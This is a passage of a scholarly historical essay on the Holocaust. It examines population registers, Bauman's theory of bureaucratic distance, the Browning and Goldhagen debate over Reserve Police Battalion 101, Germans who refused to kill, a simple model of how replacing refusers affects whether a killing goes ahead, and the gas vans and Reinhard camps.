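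In western Europe the Germans did work from lists, so the quality of the records might have made more difference there. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* reports that 73 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

The Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register, with a file on each resident from birth to death. According to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, a civil servant named Jacob Lentz had introduced the register's personal index card before the war. Under the occupation, officials adapted the system to identify Jews, and Lentz designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. His main motive seems to have been professional pride. He fits the cog account's psychological claim well, but he was hardly replaceable, since few officials would have designed such a good card.

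Black contrasts the Netherlands with France, where René Carmille ran the national statistical service. Carmille persuaded the French office for Jewish affairs to let him tabulate its census of Jews and took charge of about 140,000 forms. He then drew out the work and never delivered the lists. The Germans arrested him in 1944 for his part in the resistance, and he died in Dachau the following year. According to Black, Carmille's obstruction explains why so many more Jews survived in France than in the Netherlands.

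Friedländer replies that the Germans and the French police caught foreign Jews in France at a far higher rate than French Jews. If the lack of lists had been decisive, it would have protected both groups. More than half of the foreign Jews survived, so he exaggerates when he calls their deportation almost total, but the difference between the two groups is real.

The police in Paris could find Jews without Carmille's machines because they had a file of about 150,000 Jews, which clerks had compiled by hand after a compulsory registration in October 1940. They could search it by name, street, nationality or occupation. For the round-up of July 1942 they took out about 27,000 cards for foreign and stateless Jews, and they arrested about 13,000 people. Many of the others had gone into hiding because they had heard about it in advance, in some cases from policemen.

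It is therefore hard to say how many people Carmille saved, although he clearly took a great risk. Sabotaging handwritten files in every town hall would have taken hundreds of clerks, but once the work depended on a central tabulating office, the head of that office could delay it alone. A more loyal man in the same post could have delivered the lists with very little help.

Several other differences between the two countries probably mattered more than punch cards. The Netherlands had a civilian occupation government in which the SS was powerful, while the German army administered occupied France and had to rely on the French police. The French government at Vichy handed over foreign Jews readily but became less willing to hand over citizens, especially after bishops protested in the summer of 1942. Until that November, Jews could also flee to a large unoccupied zone, and some reached Switzerland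 or Spain. The Netherlands was small and flat, and it bordered only Germany and occupied Belgium. More than half of its Jews lived in Amsterdam, and most networks that hid people formed after the deportations were well under way.

In Belgium, the Jews of Antwerp and Brussels registered under the same German order. The Germans deported about two-thirds of those in Antwerp, where the city police helped with the round-ups in August 1942, but little more than a third of those in Brussels, where the city authorities were much less cooperative. Denmark also had good population registers, yet nearly all of its Jews escaped. The Dutch register probably did raise the death toll, because it made people easy to find and false papers harder to use. But these cases suggest that a register does most harm when the police act on it and the people listed have nowhere to go.

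### Bauman's theory of distance

Zygmunt Bauman drew heavily on Hilberg in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the most influential statement of the view that administration made the killing possible. Nazi crowds killed about a hundred Jews in the pogrom of November 1938, and Bauman pointed out that at a hundred deaths a day, killing six million would take more than 160 years. Crowds also lose their anger and go home, he argued, so a state that wants to murder millions needs an organisation that works whether or not anyone is angry. Such a state can draw on skills that "best grow and thrive in an atmosphere of the office".

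Bauman argued that such an organisation weakens moral judgement in two related ways. It divides the task so finely that nobody's own part looks like murder. The official who timetables a train then judges himself by whether it runs on time, and this technical responsibility replaces responsibility for the passengers. The organisation also distances the official from the victim. Bauman believed that people feel morally responsible mainly for those near them. Laws and ghettos removed Jews from the lives of their neighbours, and paperwork then reduced them to quantities. In order 587 the passengers appear only as a load to be taken off the train by a certain hour.

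Bauman regarded modern bureaucracy as necessary for the Holocaust but not sufficient. Britain and the United States had railways, censuses and civil services too. In his view, the Holocaust also required rulers who wanted to redesign society and remove whatever did not fit, and a country in which no independent institution was strong enough to stop them.

A more serious difficulty is that many of the killings did not happen this way. Yad Vashem's *Deportation of the Jews during the Holocaust* estimates that the deportation system carried more than half of the victims to their deaths. A very large number died outside that system, many of them shot near their homes by men who could see their faces. Even the people deported by train had first been driven out of their houses, as in Szydłowiec, by armed men who had neither distance nor paperwork to shield them.

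Michman also stresses the role of ideology. In Hamburg, people began driving Jews out of business before the government told them to. As early as April 1933, a committee of officials from several ministries, many of whom were not Nazis, wrote of purifying the German people and freeing it from an alien power. Contrary to Bauman, Michman argues that bureaucracies are normally slow and bound by rules, and that this one moved so fast because enthusiasm for the goal overcame those habits. Lawson similarly describes Hilberg's officials as enthusiastic implementers of a political vision.

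In July 1942 Albert Ganzenmüller, the second most senior official in the Transport Ministry, wrote to Karl Wolff, Himmler's chief of staff, about the trains from Warsaw to Treblinka. EHRI's *Albert Ganzenmueller* mentions the letter. Wolff replied that it gave him particular joy to hear that 5,000 members of "the chosen people" were going there every day. He was delighted even though he was far from Treblinka and dealing with a transport problem, as Bauman's theory requires.

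Bauman could answer that Wolff was a senior SS man and that the system also needed thousands of clerks who felt no such joy. This is plausible. A billing clerk at a travel agency probably had no strong feelings about the Jews on an invoice. But we cannot tell from the invoice whether distance kept him from feeling responsible, whether he agreed with the policy, or whether he was afraid to object. Bauman's theory is easier to test on people who killed at close range. If being near the victims makes people feel responsible, men ordered to shoot people from a few feet away should have refused far more often than men who drew up timetables.

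## Reserve Police Battalion 101 and the men who refused to shoot

The massacre at Józefów, a village in the Lublin district of occupied Poland, came close to a test of that prediction. In July 1942 the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 were ordered to shoot most of the village's Jews at point-blank range, and their commander let some of the men decline. *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 1992) reconstructs the day from West German interrogations of 210 members of the battalion, about 125 of which contained useful detail. The men were answering prosecutors more than twenty years later, and some had forgotten things while others lied. Browning also had to promise not to reveal most of their names.

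### Józefów

The battalion had just under 500 men, most of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg whom the army considered too old to be useful. They had been in Poland for less than three weeks. Major Wilhelm Trapp, a career policeman whom the men called Papa Trapp, spoke to them at dawn on 13 July with tears in his eyes. He said he disliked the task but the orders came from the highest authorities, and he asked them to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. The men were to send Jewish men of working age to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. Trapp then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

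After a pause one man, whom Browning calls Otto-Julius Schimke, stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp cut the captain off and took Schimke under his protection. Ten or twelve others then came forward and handed in their rifles. A lieutenant, Heinz Buchmann, had refused the evening before. He spent the day escorting about 300 workers to Lublin.

The rest of the battalion searched the houses, shot people who could not walk and gathered the others in the marketplace. Trucks took the victims to a nearby wood. At first, as many policemen as victims met each truck, and each policeman walked into the trees with the person he was about to shoot. The killing went on until about nine in the evening, some seventeen hours after the battalion arrived. By then the policemen had shot about 1,500 people.

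More men dropped out once the shooting had begun. Some asked a sergeant for other duties and got them. Others hid in the priest's garden, loitered by the trucks or missed on purpose. Captain Julius Wohlauf told two men who appealed to him that they could lie down beside the victims, but the company's first sergeant excused them at midday. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads evaded the shooting or gave it up, while at least 80 per cent carried on to the end. This rough estimate relies on cases such as that of Sergeant Hergert, who admitted excusing as many as five of his forty or fifty men.

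Being close to the victims had some of the effect that Bauman's theory predicts, but only on a minority of the men. One man talked to the mother and daughter he was about to shoot, learned that they came from the German city of Kassel, and asked to be released. Another learned that his first victim was a decorated German veteran of the First World War. The veteran begged for mercy, but the man shot him. The men who quit mostly spoke of physical disgust and seldom of principle.

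Some men also made the killing faster. Sergeant Hergert let men stop shooting when they could not go on, but when the officers worried that they would not finish in a day, he suggested that two men from each squad fetch the victims while the others went ahead to the next site.

The refusals did not save the Jews of Józefów, but the distress of the whole battalion, including the men who had shot all day, led its superiors to divide the work differently. From then on the policemen mostly drove people out of the ghettos and onto trains to Treblinka, where the camp's staff gassed them. The SS supplied auxiliaries from its training camp at Trawniki for massacres on the spot. It had recruited these Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians from prisoner-of-war camps, where they would probably have starved.

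The first joint massacre took place at Łomazy in August. The auxiliaries did most of the shooting, though German policemen took over for about two hours when the auxiliaries were too drunk to continue. Browning calculates that 1,700 people were killed in about half the time the Józefów massacre took, by about a third as many men. Deaths per participant more than tripled without any new machinery. Nobody at Łomazy offered the policemen a choice, and only two of them later claimed to have avoided shooting.

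By the end of 1943 the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews, about four-fifths of them in two massacres that November. It had also put at least 45,200 on trains to Treblinka. Together, these come to more than 160 victims for each of its 500 men, although auxiliaries, railwaymen and camp staff shared in many of these deaths.

### Conformity or conviction

Browning starts his explanation with how suddenly the men had to decide. Stepping out meant leaving their comrades and looking weak in front of them, and one man explained that "no one wants to be thought a coward". Careers mattered too. Buchmann had a prosperous family business to return to, and another man who refused was an independent craftsman. Both said they could refuse because they did not need promotion. Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann hid crippling stomach cramps from his superiors to keep his command. Browning gives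 conformity more weight than the obedience Milgram studied, because Trapp was such a weak authority figure.

Antisemitism plays a smaller part in this account. The men hardly mentioned it, but they had good reason not to, and the interrogators rarely asked. Browning thinks most of them had at least come to see Jews as part of the enemy, and so as people to whom they owed nothing. One man who shot as many as twenty people before he quit had reasoned that "without me the Jews were not going to escape their fate anyway", which was true at Józefów.

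Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and gave a much simpler explanation. He argued that an "eliminationist" antisemitism, the belief that Jews were so dangerous that Germany had to get rid of them, had become common sense in Germany during the nineteenth century, and that the policemen killed because they thought it was right. He and Browning debated this in Washington that April, and *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate*, by Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier (1996), contains their speeches.

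They agreed that the killers were ordinary Germans and that nobody had forced them. But Goldhagen pointed to signs of enthusiasm. One member of the battalion testified that so many men volunteered for the firing squads, at Józefów and elsewhere, that the officers had to leave some behind. Photographs of the killings hung on a wall, and the men could order copies. He also cited another unit, which marched prisoners away from a camp at Helmbrechts in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing, but over the next three weeks they killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march. They killed none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

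Goldhagen and Browning also drew opposite conclusions from the same statements. Goldhagen argued that if policemen worried about looking cowardly, and never about looking like friends of the Jews, their unit must have approved of the killing. If the unit had disapproved, he reasoned, peer pressure would have kept them from killing. Browning thought such statements showed a man preoccupied with how he was coping with his first hard assignment and hardly thinking about the victims.

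This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about which testimony to trust. Goldhagen discarded any testimony that excused the speaker unless other evidence confirmed it. Browning objected that this rule removes most signs of reluctance before the analysis starts, so the killers are bound to look alike. He cited a policeman who at first denied remembering any massacre. Two days later the man came back uninvited to say that he had missed his fourth victim on purpose and hidden in the woods. Goldhagen was right that defendants had strong reason to invent scruples for themselves, but they had no such reason to invent them for their comrades, since every comrade who had refused without punishment weakened the defence that nobody had a choice.

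Browning's best comparison is with fourteen young men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion but had not grown up in Germany. One witness remembered them at every action, and nobody remembered them refusing. Two of them later published memoirs that listed every small act of disobedience they could recall but did not mention Jews. Browning infers that they shot like the others. His inference rests on a single witness and on what the other sources leave out, so it is suggestive at most. Helmbrechts is harder for Browning to explain, because guards who singled out Jewish women against orders were not conforming to their superiors' wishes. Even so, a belief that nearly all Germans shared cannot explain why men in one battalion behaved so differently from each other.

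Later historians have mostly stopped choosing between the two explanations. Browning's *The Development of Holocaust Research* cites the psychologist Leonard Newman, who pointed out that people understand a situation through their culture, so situation and culture cannot be separated. Thomas Kühne and Harald Welzer examined how the Nazis changed moral norms so that loyalty to comrades and to the racial community came to include killing. Other researchers found that the earlier police battalions were better trained and more thoroughly Nazi than Battalion 101, which still became the fourth most lethal. Browning took part in the dispute he is summarising, but this compromise also concedes something to Goldhagen.

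The British and Americans secretly recorded conversations among German prisoners of war, which provide evidence that does not depend on what killers told prosecutors. Welzer and Sönke Neitzel studied these recordings, and Browning (2013) reviewed their study. Very few of the conversations mentioned the murder of the Jews. In some of those that did, prisoners criticised the horrific methods but not the policy. A man who objects only to the method, like those at Józefów who quit out of disgust, may stop objecting if somebody else does the killing or a machine does it out of his sight.

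### Germans who said no

Trapp's offer was unusual, but Germans in other units refused without one. After the war many people believed that such men had risked execution. In his 1988 study *Those Who Said "No!"*, Kitterman tested this belief against the files of the West German office that investigated Nazi crimes. He found 85 cases in which one or more Germans had refused to help kill civilians or prisoners of war. Most of them simply said no, but a police major at Sumy in Ukraine demanded to see a legal sentence against the victims and to have a judge and a prosecutor present.

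Kitterman found no proof that any of these men died for refusing, and 49 of the 85 cases had no bad consequences. Fifteen men received reprimands or threats, though most of the threats were empty, and fourteen were transferred, often home to Germany. Seven lost rank or missed promotion. Three were sent to combat units as a punishment, and one of them was killed in action. Herbert Jäger had found similar results in 1967 from 103 cases, many of which Kitterman also studied.

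Only one man in Kitterman's study, Nikolaus Hornig, went to a concentration camp. Hornig, a lawyer serving as a lieutenant in a police battalion, was ordered in November 1941 to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners of war. He refused, then gathered his men and told them that shooting defenceless people was a crime. The SS charged him mainly with undermining the troops' fighting spirit, and he spent the rest of the war in Buchenwald, where he kept his rank and pay. Browning notes that men could abstain from shooting but faced court martial if they urged others to do so. The regime could treat refusal as a private weakness, provided that it did not spread. Himmler told SS leaders in 1943 that a man whose nerves were finished could take his pension.

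The 85 cases are a poor guide to how often people refused. Nobody knows how many people were ordered to kill, and the files cover only units that prosecutors investigated and refusals that somebody remembered. Officers make up 67 per cent of the cases, far more than their share of the forces, probably because they knew the rules better and left more paperwork. Much of the evidence is the refusers' own testimony. If an angry officer shot a man on the spot for disobedience, the shooting might not appear in the files. The trials provide better evidence about such punishment. In forty-five years of trials, Browning observes, no defence lawyer produced a documented case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians, although one would have helped the defence enormously.

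### Whether refusal saved anyone

The people these men refused to kill usually died anyway. Major Bernhard Griese, who commanded a police battalion, refused to lend his men to the SS security service to shoot 365 Jews and travelled to Königsberg to get his superiors' backing. By the time he returned, the security service had shot the Jews itself. Hornig's men did not shoot the Soviet prisoners, but they had to seal off the area while others did.

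*Ordinary Soldiers*, by Prescott, Beorn and colleagues, describes a German army battalion in Belarus whose commander ordered his three companies in October 1941 to kill all the Jews in their areas. One company commander reportedly refused outright and another began killing at once. The third, Captain Friedrich Nöll, ignored the order until it came in writing. He then asked for volunteers, got none, and told his first sergeant to carry out the order. Nöll's company shot 114 people in the village of Krucha.

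Two soldiers there asked to leave the firing squad, and the sergeant agreed to release them once their replacements arrived. While they waited, they fired wide, and the sergeant told a local policeman to shoot the victim they had missed. Another soldier had got himself excused beforehand by saying that plenty of others would do it voluntarily, which the man at Józefów had used as a reason to shoot.

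Refusing to shoot had more effect when nobody else was available to do it. A few days after Józefów, Trapp's men rounded up a small number of Jews in the village of Alekzandrów and then let them go home. Browning's best guess is that Trapp had expected Trawniki men to do the shooting and they failed to turn up. If so, these people survived the day because Trapp did not want to make his own men shoot again and had nobody else to do it.

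In the clearest rescue in Kitterman's files, Albert Battel, an army officer and Nazi party member in the Polish town of Przemyśl, persuaded his commander in July 1942 to close the bridges over the San to the SS. Battel then took soldiers into the ghetto and moved between 80 and 100 Jews into the local army headquarters. They escaped that round-up, but the SS later forced the army to give them up. Battel could do this because he had troops, control of the bridges and a plausible claim that the army needed the workers. At the time he received only a reprimand and a transfer to the front, though Himmler planned to have him arrested after the war.

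### The arithmetic of replacement

A simple calculation shows how much depends on replacement. Suppose that a killing needs *n* people in sequence, and that it fails if any of them refuses and nobody takes his place. Each person refuses with probability *r*, and the organiser replaces a refuser with probability *s*. Any one step then fails with probability *r*(1 − *s*), and the killing goes ahead with probability:

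(1 − *r*(1 − *s*))^*n*

This example assumes that a killing needs ten people to carry out one step each, and that each refuses with probability 0.15, the middle of Browning's estimate for Józefów. If the organiser can replace 95 out of 100 refusers, each step fails with probability 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.0075, and the killing goes ahead with probability 0.9925^10, or about 0.93. If he can replace nobody, that probability falls to 0.85^10, or about 0.20.

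People's consciences are the same in both cases. There is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will refuse, but in the first case a refusal hardly ever stops the killing. The efficiency argument starts from the observation that conscience stopped very little of the killing. That could be because few people refused or because organisers easily replaced those who did, and the evidence from Józefów and Krucha points more to replacement.

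Machines that never refuse reduce *r* to zero, so the killing is certain to go ahead. This raises its probability by 7 percentage points where refusers are easy to replace and by 80 where they are irreplaceable. The efficiency argument is therefore nearly right about a regime with plenty of willing substitutes, but badly wrong about one that depends on a few people it cannot replace. A history of easily replaced policemen cannot be used to judge the second kind of regime.

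The formula fits a chain of officials better than a firing squad, which can carry on more slowly with a man missing. More seriously, it wrongly treats refusals as independent. At Józefów nobody moved until Schimke did, and the others followed when they saw Trapp protect him. Suppose instead that either all ten people refuse together, again with probability 0.15, or none does. An organiser who could easily replace one refuser might be unable to replace ten at once. If so, the killing would go ahead with probability 0.85, compared with 0.93 when each man decides alone. The difference grows as joint refusal becomes more likely, and in some countries larger groups did refuse together.

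But if every person is irreplaceable, acting together makes things worse for the victims. The probability that the killing goes ahead rises from 0.20 to 0.85, because a single refusal would have stopped it and the refusals now all fall on the same few occasions. People can also copy each other's silence. Later that day at Józefów, Sergeant Heinrich Steinmetz repeated Trapp's offer to his platoon and nobody accepted, though several of his men asked to leave once they had started shooting.

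## From shooting to gas vans and death camps

Major Trapp's superiors dealt with the distress of Battalion 101 by bringing in auxiliaries to shoot and by sending most of the victims to Treblinka. By then, SS leaders had spent almost a year looking for a way to kill Jews without making Germans shoot them. The gas vans and death camps they adopted were the twentieth century's main attempt to mechanise mass murder, so they are the closest historical test of whether machines changed only the efficiency of the killing.

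### Himmler in Minsk

In August 1941 Himmler visited Minsk, in occupied Belarus, and watched an Einsatzgruppe shoot about a hundred people. The four Einsatzgruppen were mobile SS and police units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union to murder Jews and Communist officials. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the senior SS and police commander in the region, said after the war that the sight had shaken Himmler, and claimed to have warned him that such work would turn the men into "neurotics or savages". Himmler then asked the unit's commander, Arthur Nebe, to find another method of killing, and in September Nebe's staff experimented on psychiatric patients.

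When Bach-Zelewski told this story, he had good reason to seem troubled by the shootings. But *The Good Old Days*, edited by Klee, Dressen and Riess, includes statements from other perpetrators who gave the same explanation. Walter Rauff, whose office at SS headquarters supplied the gas vans, said he had thought mainly of the strain on the shooters, which the vans would remove. August Becker, the chemist who inspected the vans, recalled commanders complaining that their men could not endure the shootings indefinitely. A letter that Becker wrote to Rauff in May 1942 is better evidence than either statement, because neither man had reason to impress a court at the time. Becker wrote that some units were making their own men unload the vans, and that he had warned the commanders this could do the men enormous psychological harm.

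The strain affected some of the men, but not all. Nestar Russell, who has studied the Holocaust alongside Milgram's experiments, cites an army psychiatrist's estimate that about 20 per cent of the men suffered psychological disorders because of the shootings. A member of one squad remembered that many men had to stop, while others could not get enough of the executions and kept volunteering.

SS leaders also had other motives. They had too few men to shoot all the Jews in the conquered Soviet territories at once, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, and the number of intended victims was growing. In an expert report, PHDN's *Evidence for the Implementation*, Browning traces this growth through the war diary of Police Battalion 322. In early August 1941, one of its companies shot Jewish men on the way to Minsk but spared women and children. On 1 September, the same company helped shoot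 a group that included 64 women, supposedly because they had not worn the Jewish star. By early October, the battalion was shooting both Jewish men and women.

The SS could also spare its men by making other people shoot, as it did at Łomazy in 1942. In August 1941, at Belaya Tserkov in Ukraine, the SS officer August Häfner objected when his commander, Paul Blobel, ordered him to have about 90 small children killed. Häfner argued that the young soldiers of the Waffen-SS, the organisation's military branch, could not do it, and that his own men had small children themselves. After about ten minutes, the two men agreed to use Ukrainian militiamen, who stood trembling around the grave before they fired. A member of another unit said such arrangements were meant "to preserve the psychological equilibrium of our own people".

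The number of eastern European auxiliaries grew from 33,000 at the end of 1941 to about 300,000 in January 1943. In Lithuania, Karl Jäger's unit reported killing more than 130,000 people in under five months. It attributed the killings to eight or ten "reliable" Germans working with Lithuanian partisans, but by the end of 1941 about 8,000 Lithuanians were serving in forces under Jäger's control.

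### The gas vans

From November 1941, Rauff's office sent about 15 gas vans to the Einsatzgruppen. The vans were spread over the whole of the occupied Soviet Union, could not kill people as quickly as a large firing squad, and performed badly on muddy roads.

Reports on the gas vans' reliability conflict. A letter to Rauff in June 1942 stated that three vans had been used to kill 97,000 people since December without a single fault. This probably refers to the camp at Chełmno, which had three vans and a large number of victims. According to the Jewish Museum in Prague's *Mobile gas chambers (Gaswagen)*, the vans in Minsk broke down so often that the police frequently used them just to carry people to the firing squad. Yet the Germans in Minsk also asked Becker for more vans, because the three they had were not enough.

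Several units went back to shooting because the vans made things worse for their men. The men could hear the people inside, and someone had to remove the bodies. An officer named Schuchart told one of his men that he would rather be shot than enter the van. After the unit complained, he refused to use the vans again, saying he could not persuade his men to. Hans Stark, an SS man who served at Auschwitz, later told a court that gassing people was cowardly and that shooting them was "entirely different". When the judge asked whether he had thought the gassing wrong, he said certainly not.

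Becker said he could not take any more after watching the killings in Minsk. He returned to Berlin and complained to Rauff's deputy, Friedrich Pradel, about how the operators were using the vans. Pradel listened in silence, told him to write a report and sent him to the cashier to settle his travel expenses.

The vans caused fewer problems at Chełmno, in German-annexed Poland. Herbert Lange, the first commandant, brought a team that had already killed psychiatric patients with gas. He recruited policemen from Łódź by offering a daily bonus that doubled their pay and telling them they would only stand guard. One recruit, Alois Häfele, later became a key figure in the killing itself. Polish and then Jewish prisoners had to unload the vans and bury the dead. The guards shot Jewish prisoners who refused or became too weak to work, usually five or six in an evening.

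In eleven weeks at the start of 1942, men under Lange and his successor killed 44,064 Jews from the Łódź ghetto. In April, Himmler ordered them to kill 10,000 Jews from Germany and other western countries, and they did so within about four weeks. The Einsatzgruppen had much the same vans, but Chełmno also had hand-picked staff, a fixed site and prisoners to do the work the Germans found hardest to bear. This organisation seems to have spared the killers more distress than the vans did.

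### The Reinhard camps and their workers

Operation Reinhard applied this arrangement on a much larger scale. It was the programme to murder the Jews of the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Germany ruled without annexing. The historian Yitzhak Arad dates the decision to the first half of October 1941 in EHRI's *Camps of Operation Reinhard*. Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in Lublin, wanted to remove the Jews from the region and then settle Germans there. Belzec opened in March 1942, Sobibor in May and Treblinka in July. Christian Wirth developed the method of killing and later supervised all three camps. Like most of the German staff, he had worked in T4, the regime's programme for murdering disabled people.

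In *Operation Reinhard*, Arad estimates that each camp had 20 to 35 Germans, 90 to 130 auxiliary guards from Trawniki, and 700 to 1,000 Jewish prisoners who did the physical work under threat of death. He adds that even the lowest-ranking SS men there were non-commissioned officers. The camps used building materials and fuel from the surrounding area, so their commanders did not depend on distant suppliers.

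The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Reinhard (Einsatz Reinhard)* puts the number of Jews killed at no fewer than 434,508 at Belzec, no fewer than 167,000 at Sobibor and about 925,000 at Treblinka, or roughly 1.53 million in total. The three camps together had between 60 and 105 German posts, or between 14,500 and 25,400 deaths per post. Including guards and prisoners, there were between 2,430 and 3,495 places, or between 440 and 630 deaths per place.

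The second result is so much lower because Germans held only 2 or 3 per cent of the places. The apparent productivity of a machine was therefore largely the work of prisoners, who laboured under threat of death and were not responsible as the Germans were. In the early months the SS killed most of these prisoners after a few days or weeks and replaced them from new transports. Many more people therefore worked in the camps than there were places, and deaths per worker were lower still.

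The gap between German labour and total labour was just as large in some of the shootings.

| Operation | Deaths | People or posts counted | Deaths for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einsatzgruppe D, one year | 90,000 | 400 to 500 members | 180 to 225 |
| Jäger's unit, Germans only | 130,000 | 8 to 10 | 13,000 to 16,250 |
| Jäger's unit, with all the Lithuanian forces | 130,000 | about 8,000 | about 16 |
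| Reinhard camps, Germans only | 1.53 million | 60 to 105 | 14,500 to 25,400 |
| Reinhard camps, Germans and guards | 1.53 million | 330 to 495 | 3,100 to 4,600 |
| Reinhard camps, with prisoners | 1.53 million | 2,430 to 3,495 | 440 to 630 |

The Einsatzgruppe D figures come from its commander, Otto Ohlendorf. The comparison is only rough, because the rows cover different lengths of time and many of the 8,000 Lithuanians may never have shot anybody. But Jäger's unit had almost as many deaths per German as the death camps, because it had few Germans and Lithuanians did most of the killing. A high number of deaths per German is therefore poor evidence of mechanisation. The number of deaths per German or guard in the camps is better evidence, because it is far higher than the number per member of Einsatzgruppe D.

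Deaths per post also depended on how many people the trains brought. Sobibor was open for longer than Treblinka and had a staff of similar size, but more than five times as many people died at Treblinka, which received the Jews of Warsaw.

Keeping experienced forced labourers alive was useful to the SS but also risky. According to Richard Glazar, who escaped from Treblinka, the prisoners there noticed from November 1942 that the SS was sparing them, because the commandant wanted to keep trained workers. This gave them time to organise. They revolted in August 1943, and the prisoners at Sobibor revolted that October. Arad credits the uprisings with the survival of more than a hundred people. The revolts came too late to save most of the victims. They also frightened Himmler into ordering the murder of the Jews who remained in labour camps in the Lublin district. The SS returned to shooting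 for these murders. In Operation Harvest Festival, in November 1943, more than 2,000 shooters from the Waffen-SS and the police killed about 42,000 people in two days.

### The people outside the camps

None of these figures includes the people who brought the victims to the camps. Globocnik's deportation staff, under Hermann Höfle, coordinated the transports. Regional SS and police commanders then emptied the ghettos with help from civilian officials and men from Trawniki, and railwaymen ran the trains. The number of people involved is hard to establish because most of them also had other duties.

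Battalion 101's record allows a very rough estimate of the labour that deportation required. Its 500 men put at least 45,200 people on trains to Treblinka, or about 90 for each man. At that rate, the police would have needed about 17,000 men to deport all 1.53 million victims. Adding these men to the people working in the camps lowers the deaths per participant to about 75, even without the railwaymen. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the battalion had helpers that the calculation leaves out, it spent much of its time on other killings, and other police forces had arrested some of the victims in western Europe. Even so, the camps probably saved little labour at the killing site compared with the labour needed to empty hundreds of ghettos.

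As news of the camps spread, the Germans needed more men and more violence to fill each transport. A few prisoners escaped and went back to warn the ghettos. At first many people refused to believe the rumours, Arad writes, but later tens of thousands hid or fled to the forests, and thousands jumped from the trains. In December 1942 a group of young people arriving at Treblinka fought the guards with knives and a grenade. Soon afterwards the commandant, Franz Stangl, had a fake railway station built to deceive later arrivals.

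Nearly all the people who hid or jumped still died, because few local people would shelter them and some handed them over to the Germans or murdered them. The leaks slowed the killers and made more work for them, but a warning rarely saved anyone who had nowhere to go.

### Stone's hundred days

The mathematical biologist Lewi Stone measured the rate of killing in *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019). The Germans had destroyed most of their records, so he used tables Arad published in 1987, which list the date, number of people and camp for about 480 deportations from 393 Polish towns and ghettos. Stone counted each person's arrival as a death, since the SS killed almost everyone sent to these camps within hours. He could then plot the deaths by day, whereas most earlier accounts gave yearly totals. He also added estimates for the firing squads and for Auschwitz.

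Stone found that the Germans murdered more than 1.47 million Jews in the 100 days between 27 July and 4 November 1942, over a quarter of all the Jews killed in the war. That is about 14,700 people a day, nearly double the rate usually given for Rwanda in 1994. Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust* breaks the total down into over a million deaths in the three Reinhard camps, about 91,000 at Auschwitz and about 301,000 by shooting. Even at the height of the death camps, about one victim in five was shot. For August to October alone, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that the squads shot 292,000 of 1.32 million victims, a similar share.

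The surge followed an order from Himmler, who on 19 July told his men to clear the General Government of Jews by the end of the year, except for those in a few labour camps. Stone also cites an SS officer who recalled that Hitler "ordered all action speeded up" on 23 July. By November the rate had collapsed because, Stone argues in The Conversation, hardly any Jews were left in the region to kill. If he is right, the slowdown was not caused by exhaustion or unwillingness among the staff.

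Arad had to estimate many of the numbers, so the daily figures are less exact than they look. A separate German source, a telegram in which Höfle reported the camps' totals for 1942, supports the scale of the killing. Because those totals cover the whole year, they cannot confirm the pace within the 100 days. British codebreakers decoded the telegram in January 1943 but probably missed its significance, and historians recognised what it was only in 2000. Stone mentions it in a Scientific American interview, *A Biologist Reconstructs the Grotesque Efficiency of the Nazis’ Killing Machine*.

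Browning welcomed the study but told Live Science that historians already knew how uneven the killing had been. He had written in *Ordinary Men* that 75 to 80 per cent of the Holocaust's eventual victims were still alive in mid-March 1942 and that eleven months later the same proportion were dead.

Human ambition also interrupted the killing. Irmfried Eberl, Treblinka's first commandant, wanted his camp to kill more people than the other two camps and accepted about 312,500 people in five weeks. Trains backed up outside the gates, where many passengers died of thirst and heat, and prisoners began to escape in the chaos. Globocnik and Wirth dismissed Eberl and replaced him with Stangl. Eberl had done more than his superiors wanted, and this had made the camp less efficient.

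### How most victims died

Over the whole war, gas killed fewer of the victims than the image of a death factory implies. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* divides the six million roughly as follows:

| How or where they died | Jewish deaths | Share of six million |
|---|---|---|
| At the five killing centres, mostly by gas | 2.7 million | 45% |
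| In mass shootings and related massacres | 2 million | 33% |
| In ghettos, labour camps and concentration camps, from hunger, disease and abuse | 800,000 to 1 million | 13% to 17% |
| In other violence, including on marches and trains | at least 250,000 | at least 4% |

The killing centres were the three Reinhard camps, Chełmno and Auschwitz-Birkenau. Their death toll includes some Auschwitz prisoners who died in other ways, so gas accounts for slightly less than 45 per cent. The shootings took place in more than 1,500 towns and villages and continued long after the camps had opened, so mechanisation added to the older methods without replacing them.

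### Did easier killing mean more killing?

Russell gives the most developed account of why the methods changed. He argues that Hitler and Himmler set the goal but left commanders in the field to work out how to achieve it. Those commanders found ways to make killing less distressing for the killers, so more ordinary men could take part for longer. The rising death toll then encouraged the leadership to demand more. *An Important Milgram-Holocaust Linkage* (Russell, 2017) connects this process to Milgram's experiments through what Weber called formal rationality, the methodical search for the best means to a given end.

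Russell argues that when SS men spoke of a "humane" method, they mostly meant one that was easy on themselves. In their ideal method, the victims would not know they were about to die, the killers would not have to touch, see or hear them, death would be immediate, and the bodies would show no wounds. The gas vans fell far short of this ideal, while the camps came closer, at least for the Germans. Stangl said most of the Germans there never saw anybody dying or dead, and that he avoided the barracks where people undressed because he could not bear to talk to them.

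The murder of psychiatric patients supports Russell particularly well, because a specialist team with a machine could do what an experienced mass murderer would no longer ask of his men. Franz Walter Stahlecker's Einsatzgruppe A shot 748 patients in Lithuania in October 1941. The patients did not follow instructions and panicked, which made the shooting harder on the men. When the army asked for a similar massacre at another institution, Stahlecker refused and told Himmler that the army should do it itself. That same month, Himmler decided to fly Lange's gassing unit to Novgorod to kill the patients of three hospitals.

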